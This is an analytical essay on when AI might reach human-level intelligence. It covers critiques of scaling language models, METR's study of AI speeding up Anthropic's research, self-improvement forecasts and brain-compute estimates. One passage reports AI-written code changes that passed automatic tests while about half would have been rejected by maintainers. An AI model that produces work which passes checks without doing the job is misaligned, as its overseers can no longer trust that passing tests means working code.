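**Intelligence is all in the brain.** Here Mitchell directly attacked the plan to match the brain's computing power and then write the software. She quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compared the trillions of connections in the brain with the billions in the largest networks of the time and said he was "sure the hardware people will fix that". She countered with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on the body. Neuroscientists have found close links between the brain circuits for thinking and those for sensing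 and moving, and linguists have found that people use physical metaphors to talk about abstract ideas. Mitchell also doubted that intelligence could be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She quoted Brooks too, who thought that Moore's law had produced enough progress to convince researchers that a dead-end approach was the right one.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, summarises her point as one about method: it is hard to understand intelligence without looking at the body and its surroundings. She was not claiming that the body contains an extra ingredient of thought.

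The evidence for embodiment comes from people, who learn through their bodies. It explains how people develop common sense, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire similar knowledge another way, such as from the enormous amount people have written.

### The case against scaling up language models

In 2021 Mitchell described an unresolved debate about whether larger networks and more data would be enough, or whether "something more fundamental is missing". The argument now centres on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers scale these models up by adding connections, data and computing power.

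Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, is the best-known critic of this approach. While he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to it. He thinks that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, and that they can't learn this well from text alone. He does not think that neural networks have failed or that machines should go back to hand-written rules.

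Many researchers shared his doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a study of the field's future. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

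The result concerns a method and gives no date, so a person could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years from a new idea. Stuart Russell, for example, who was on the panel behind the study, told *New Scientist*, as quoted by TechSpot, that the vast investment in scaling without a matching effort to understand the systems was misplaced. But Mitchell also quotes his prediction that superintelligent AI will "probably happen in the lifetime of my children".

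AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, and AAAI (2025) warns in its chapter on the second topic that this self-selection can cause bias. The 76% may therefore describe a smaller and more interested group than the full 475. Still, self-selection alone can't easily explain such a large majority, which is good evidence that many specialists in early 2025 thought the field needed something new.

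Symbolic techniques are one candidate for what is missing. Of the respondents who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. Symbolic programs work with explicit facts and rules, as the early AI programs did. If the facts are true and the rules are sound, the conclusion is certain to be correct. By contrast, the AAAI panel called the reasoning of language models "plausible" because it lacks this guarantee.

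Marcus's main objection to language models is that they are unreliable. He argues that networks which learn statistical patterns will keep making unpredictable errors, including confidently stating falsehoods, and that a dependable system has to combine learning with explicit rules and facts. Reliability matters most for independent work. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 37% of such jobs, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%.

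The calculation overstates the effect of errors because it assumes that the system never notices a mistake. A program that fails its tests can be rewritten, and a person who often makes errors can still do good work by checking it. Developers have also adopted part of what Marcus recommends. The AAAI panel describes language models that look up documents before answering and use calculators, databases and formal reasoning programs, but it also reported that most scientists were pessimistic about solving the problem of false statements in the near future.

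The chapter on embodied AI comes closest to LeCun's argument. Written text leaves out much of what everyone knows, since nobody bothers to write down that a cup falls when dropped. A system that only watches the world tends to learn which events occur together, whereas one that can act can test which event causes the other. But the panel described embodiment as a sufficient basis for learning about causes, "not strictly necessary", and it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied machines that perform at human level or beyond.

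### The Chinese room and Gödel's theorem

According to two philosophical arguments, human minds have something that computers can never have, but only one of these arguments is about what machines will be able to do.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man uses the rulebook to match the shapes of the characters and passes out answers that a native speaker could have written. Because the man understands none of it, Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle's argument is about whether a machine understands, and because he assumes that its answers are perfect, the argument gives no reason to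 expect that a machine will fail at any task.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could match the insight of human mathematicians. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. According to the theorem, if a set of formal rules covers basic arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction, there is a true statement about numbers that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true. If they can, their insight cannot come from following such rules, and a computer program is a set of rules.

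If Penrose is right, he has found the kind of ability that Moravec said would prove his own view wrong. The usual objection is that a mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows this about any rules that may govern their own thinking, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. The statements are also so unusual that a machine could fail on them and still do all the mathematics that people are ever likely to want.

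### A barrier that fell

Arguments that something is missing become testable when somebody names a task that machines cannot do. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can do this without special knowledge. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so a system cannot succeed just by remembering answers. The puzzles therefore seemed to test the ability to form abstract concepts, which Mitchell had found lacking in neural networks.

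Leading AI systems scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 and over 90% in 2026. Scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, have also risen steeply.

The systems that did this were still language models, although developers had trained them to reason at length before answering. It is debatable whether that training scaled up a current approach or introduced a new idea, but the improvement took about a year and required no theory of human cognition. ARC-AGI-2 was therefore not proof of a fundamental limit.

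Mitchell's warning about names applies here too. A score above 90% means that a system can solve these puzzles, and having "AGI" in the test's name does not make the score evidence of anything more. Developers also knew about the test and had good reason to train their systems on similar problems. But such training cannot explain every result that counts against the sceptics, because AI has also progressed elsewhere. Mitchell listed self-driving cars and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than expected. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though years later than the companies promised, and millions of people converse with language models. The AAAI panel remarked that even in 2020 most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behaviour with instructions in plain English.

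In these cases the sceptics were right that the task was harder than the optimists thought, but wrong whenever they inferred that current methods could not do it.

### The gaps that sceptics still point to

According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel found in early 2025 that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, had no structured memory of particular events, and were poor at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world.

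The panel's judgement on planning is now the most out of date. AI agents, language models that can use tools and act on a computer, now carry out programming work that would take a skilled person hours. When the panel was writing, most systems could manage only much shorter tasks. Programming is a favourable case, though, because a system can run its code to check whether it works.

The missing ability that sceptics now stress most is continual learning. A person who starts a new job gets better at it every week. A language model learns during training, and its developer normally leaves its connections unchanged afterwards. The model can use information in the text it is given, but it does not carry what it learns there over to its next task unless someone saves the text. Some sceptics think this rules out general intelligence altogether, because they define intelligence as the ability to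 learn new things quickly from a few examples. In their view, a large stock of skills acquired slowly from huge amounts of data is no substitute.

Developers partly work around the problem by letting a system write notes to itself and read them later, which also gives it a rough memory of past events, and by releasing retrained models every few months. People rely on notes too, but a surgeon could not learn to operate from notes alone, and it is uncertain how much of a job a machine can learn this way. A fair test would be to give a system an unfamiliar job for several months and compare its improvement with a human beginner's.

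How much the lack of continual learning matters depends on the definition of human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser's definition allows a machine six months of training for each occupation and does not require it to learn on the job, so a developer could meet it by retraining a model for every profession. Independent thought is more demanding, because someone who works on a hard problem for a year has to build on what they learned in the first month.

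The evidence on whether machines can learn about causes is mixed. The AAAI panel thought that a system which only observes will tend to learn correlations, but an agent that can run a program, change one line and run it again is carrying out a small experiment. It can learn about causes inside a computer this way, without a body. Experiments in the physical world are slower, and mistakes there are harder to undo. In 2025 the panel wrote that nobody could yet build a machine that acts in the world with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's forecast, which includes physical movement, but much weaker evidence against a forecast of creative and independent thought, since some of that thought, such as proving theorems, doesn't require physical movement.

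## The argument that AI is speeding up its own development

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on the falling price of computing. A newer argument for an early date is that AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems, which could start the self-accelerating loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. No machine could do any of that work then. AI companies now use their own models in research every day, so it has become possible to measure how much difference the models make.

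The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, though the name is still slightly misleading because human researchers run the process and use AI mainly as an assistant.

The argument works only if AI already speeds up research noticeably and the speed-up keeps growing as the systems improve. There is much more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### METR's study of Anthropic

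The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and documents about research that AI had done without help. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

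The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Press accounts give different ranges for the acceleration because METR published more than one. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index. METR's researchers also judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. An acceleration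 by a factor of 1.1 would be hard to notice, so the finding depends a good deal on the choice of method.

Anthropic's own report on Haiku 5.5, a small model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

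Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

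METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see anything. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt that such a group can act as a check on Anthropic. Yet METR went further than the company had in public. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and the company called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

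Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to take extra precautions once AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed this threshold.

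### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more computing power each year, but that growth did not speed up when test scores began rising faster. This counts against the view that computing power alone determines how fast AI improves.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's researchers thought a hiring spree, a new source of data or a major discovery could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate, so readers have only a sketch of the argument.

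The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments. In 2024, OpenAI started training models on a large scale to reason at length before answering, and its scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. The best models in the industry are not improving at four times the original rate, which one might expect if AI assistance had caused the second change on top of the first. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

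METR saw internal data on this kind of training and still credited most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are not public. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should keep rising at roughly their present rate, whereas the rate should increase again if its models are doing more and more of the research.

Part of the change may also be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change, and left open how much was due to AI. Ruling out training compute does not rule out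 their explanation, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, because researchers' work is only one of the things that progress depends on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, estimated the size of the effect. The calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

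1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. The two multiply to give effective compute, so their growth rates add up. If training compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, and widened this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
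2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. She assumed that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With experiment compute on its old path, making discoveries *k* times as fast takes *k*<sup>2</sup> times as much labour, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as people could supply without AI.

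The range in the first step follows from simple algebra. Let *a* be the rate at which the algorithms improve and *c* the rate at which training compute grows. To double *a* + *c* while *c* stays the same, the algorithms have to improve at a rate of 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their old rate. This multiple is 2.5 if training compute grows half as fast as the algorithms improve, and 3 if it grows equally fast.

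In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa guessed that overall progress would double when individual researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's figure is nearly three times as high. Both are rough, because nobody has measured how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Anthropic's employees gave answers close to Cotra's. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

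There is also an arithmetical reason to doubt a twelvefold gain. If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly but gave no help with the rest, the researcher would become ten times as fast, and could go no faster until AI helped with the last tenth. For a twelvefold gain, all the work that people still do by themselves, including choosing experiments and checking results, must have taken less than one-twelfth of their time before they used AI.

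Experiments have produced far smaller gains. In early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group now took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits took 4% less. METR warned that these estimated speedups could be much too low, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out. The models were also much weaker than those Anthropic's staff used in October 2026. The experiments are better evidence that people misjudge their own speed than of what current models can do.

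The amount of code people write is another imperfect guide. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa thought it implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, but he cautioned that AI may use more lines to do the same job and that researchers may ask for code they would never have bothered to write themselves.

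### Forecasts based on the acceleration

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. In an update on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9. They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, their name for the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human ones. They used several methods:

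| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
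| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Before METR's report, even the most confident of the forecasters gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After the report, they all concluded that it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. This is close to what Kurzweil predicted, but without the emotions and physical movement.

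The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less convincing than it looks. Several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, and one uses the employee polls that METR considered very weak. Even the most optimistic version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. To get the February 2027 date, the forecasters used only the few runs that had got this right. If the model was wrong about the present because it misrepresents how research works, those runs may be wrong about 2027 too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

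The third method in the table draws on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, which classifies research work by how much of it Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the figures and found near-complete automation plausible by the end of 2027. A straight extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first quarter. They may well be harder, because researchers first hand over the work that AI does best.

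The group's 2027 forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the forecasters want the whole industry to pause. If companies slow down and 2027 passes without an automated researcher, that alone won't show whether the forecast was sound.

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a slightly later estimate of 2028 or 2029 for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He has often said that AI systems lack abilities such as continual learning, long-term planning and consistent performance. If adding these abilities requires new ideas, faster programming and testing will help only up to a point, and the date will depend on whether AI can also help find those ideas.

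### Tests and real research

The index that METR used favours tasks that are easy to check, because a computer can mark thousands of answers to them. Much research cannot be marked automatically. For example, a researcher may work for weeks on a question that turns out to be badly posed. METR listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too high, but it also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated the growth in practical usefulness.

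Even in programming, where checking is easy, code can pass a test without doing the job. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of AI-written code changes that had passed automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made the most detailed case that the tests mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their own companies. At Google, AI completed 80% of tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates of this length based on test scores were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The gap was also widening, since OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

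Part of the gap arises because METR's task times are for a generally skilled programmer, and by one estimate a specialist who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave the test-based estimates three or four times too high.

Naam's figures do not contradict METR's main finding, because an assistant that needs attention every 15 minutes can still make someone much faster. Anthropic has also not published comparable data, so its models may do better than its rivals'. The figures are stronger evidence against the forecasts for 2027, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without people altogether. METR reported that AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and could not yet make the most important contributions on its own, although there were signs that independent work would soon matter more.

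On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which does not depend on test questions. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity and asked other companies to do the same. Such figures would make it easier to see whether the whole industry is speeding up, though predicting text well is not the same as doing research.

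### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research without setting off the runaway growth that Good described. Better systems add research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. Whether growth runs away depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose it takes researchers twelve months to double the quality of their algorithms. If the improved systems then help enough to make each doubling take 20% less time than the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. These times add up to no more than 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, however many doublings there are. In reality something would run out first, but progress would be extremely fast until it did. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, progress slows even while AI does a growing share of the work.

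In a July 2026 note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, an economist who writes for METR, discussed a model of when the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and his co-authors judged that it was not yet strong enough. METR reported a larger speed-up in November than many specialists had expected, but this does not settle whether the feedback can sustain itself, because its strength depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

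Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. The public data do not yet show compounding. Nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's scores as rising along a roughly straight line since late 2025, steeper than the earlier line but not visibly curving upwards. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again. It also found no major shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next twelve months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its final view.

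## Whether computers now match the brain's computing power

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain by about 2020, and Moravec expected one in the 2020s. If the brain does as little computing as Moravec thought, $1,000 worth of chips now roughly matches it. A match at that price is still about forty years away if the highest of the experiment-based estimates discussed below is right.

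### Counting signals between neurons

The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His background is in philosophy, but he consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does, though a better design might need less.

His main method multiplies three numbers:

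1. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. Each synapse receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second in total.
3. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, so a computer can imitate it with one addition. More detailed models follow how the effect builds up and fades, and one of them takes 40 operations. Carlsmith allowed up to 100.

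The result is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

Older estimates assumed that synapses were much more active. Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations per second for each connection, and Bostrom allowed 100 signals. Carlsmith thought such rates were too high, mainly because the brain could not supply enough energy for them. He cited a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which found that neurons in the cortex firing just 1.8 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If Kurzweil had assumed one signal a second and changed nothing else, his estimate would have been 10<sup>14</sup>, the same as Moravec's.

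A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Models of a single neuron need from 100 to a million operations per second, so 100 billion neurons would again need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith guessed that learning would fit within the same range, though he was very unsure. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because he did not work them out independently. He started from one operation per signal and checked how much a margin of 10 or 100 times would cover.

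Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed.

His estimate depends heavily on counting operations only when a signal arrives. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal arrived, the total would be at least 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>.

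The method can also give a figure that is far too high. Someone who did not understand computer chips might apply it to Nvidia's V100 by counting one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at each of its billion clock ticks a second, which gives 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. The chip does about 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, 200,000 times fewer. The same error is possible with the brain, because neuroscientists do not know whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole arithmetic circuit.

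### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided this problem by starting from the retina, whose function scientists understood. But his figure of 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second covers only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, adjusts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals the retina sends to the brain in response to natural images. Carlsmith scaled up two of these networks to cover the whole retina and got roughly 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on the network and on whether one scales by neurons, volume or synapses.

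Carlsmith gave these results little weight. The networks reproduce the retina's signals, a different task from finding edges, and nobody knows how much of a network could be shared between cells. One network was trained on data from salamanders. Still, the results weaken the part of Moravec's argument that looked most secure, because they leave the retina's computing power uncertain by a factor of thousands.

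### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets a very high upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. The researcher Anders Sandberg divided the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, by this minimum and got 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. The standard formula gives a higher minimum than Sandberg used, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. This limit applies only to operations that erase information. The brain's true figure is probably much lower, because living cells use far more energy than the minimum.

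Another approach starts from how fast the brain moves information. Computer scientists measure this in traversed edges per second, or TEPS, the number of links in a large network that a computer can follow each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points of a network and synapses as its links, and estimates that the brain manages 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts this to about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> ordinary operations per second, using the ratio of operations to TEPS found in eight supercomputers. The conversion assumes that the brain balances communication and calculation as a supercomputer does, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

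AI Impacts also collected published estimates, which range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup>. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions. The engineer Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs and concluded that the brain's basic abilities need less than 10<sup>15</sup>. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that copying a brain in detail would take 10<sup>18</sup> for a simulation of neurons firing, 10<sup>22</sup> if it includes the electrical processes inside each neuron, and 10<sup>25</sup> if it also includes the chemistry. Drexler's kind of figure is the relevant one for forecasting machine intelligence, unless copying a brain turns out to be the only way to build an intelligent machine.

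### If a single neuron is a network

All the lower estimates treat a neuron as a fairly simple device. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tested this by training an artificial neural network to predict the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. They needed a seven-layer network, which by Carlsmith's calculation performs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, 20,000 times the top of his range. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network was enough, so the complexity seems to come from that receptor.

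The computer scientist Tim Dettmers reached a similar total of 10<sup>21</sup>. According to *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, he considers even this an underestimate and thinks it means computers will not match the brain this century.

Carlsmith's best reply is that predicting a system's behavior can take far more computing than the system itself performs. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought that a smaller network might do the same job. They had trained theirs to predict the neuron's voltage and the exact timing of its signals, and the brain may not need that much detail.

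Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, suggested another reason to expect a lower figure. A neuron receives signals on branching dendrites, and each branch can process its inputs before passing on the result. In Carlsmith's example, a simple neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 operations to simulate: 1,000 additions and ten more to decide on the output. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own processing step, raises the total to only 1,120. But if a computer has to update every branch each millisecond while signals arrive only about once a second, the branches could make the simulation require hundreds of times more computation.

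*Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that evolution had to build a brain that runs on 20 watts and fits through the birth canal. Some of the brain's complexity may exist to save energy and space, in which case a machine without those constraints could leave it out.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do much more than they do in the simple models. But AI provides some evidence against the highest figures. Language models now write programs and prove theorems using far less than 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, a rate that would require about a million of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. So at least some demanding intellectual work does not need nearly that much computing power, though other abilities might.

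### How the estimate changes the date

The number of years until $1,000 buys as much computing as the brain does is

years = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B* / *C*)

where *B* is the brain's operations per second, *C* is the number that $1,000 buys today, and *d* is how many years price-performance takes to double. The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. If the brain does eight times as much as today's $1,000 computer, price-performance has to double three times.

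Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, a gap of about 7.6 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 200). Choosing one over the other moves the date when computers match the brain by about 8 years if price-performance doubles every year, and by 15 if it doubles every two years. The top of Carlsmith's range is 10,000 times the bottom, a gap of 13.3 doublings, or about 13 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower. Uncertainty about the brain alone can therefore move the date by more than a quarter of a century.

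### What $1,000 buys

People also disagree about how fast chips are, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits make arithmetic faster but less precise. Scientific computing often needs 64 bits, while AI usually needs 16 or fewer. Carlsmith guessed that 8 would be enough to represent the signals at a synapse.

Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, in 2025 at $1,999. Its specifications give a peak of about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second with 32-bit numbers, or 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per $1,000. Nvidia also advertises a figure 32 times as high, a difference of five doublings, but that figure assumes 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero.

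Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the 2025 price of an H100, a data-centre chip, at $26,000. The H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16 bits, or 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> per $1,000. Newer chips are better value. Epoch's figures imply that all the AI chips companies bought at the end of 2025 averaged about 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second per $1,000 at 16 bits, and roughly twice as many at 8 bits.

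Kurzweil forecast that a computer matching the brain would cost $1,000 by about 2020. He estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and by that measure the forecast failed. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, so $1,000 bought 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, 2,000 times too few. Gaming cards were better value, but a chart by Ponce, based on Epoch's data, shows that even in 2022 the best-value card delivered only a little over 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for $1,000. A $1,000 computer matched the brain by 2020 only if the brain's computing power is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

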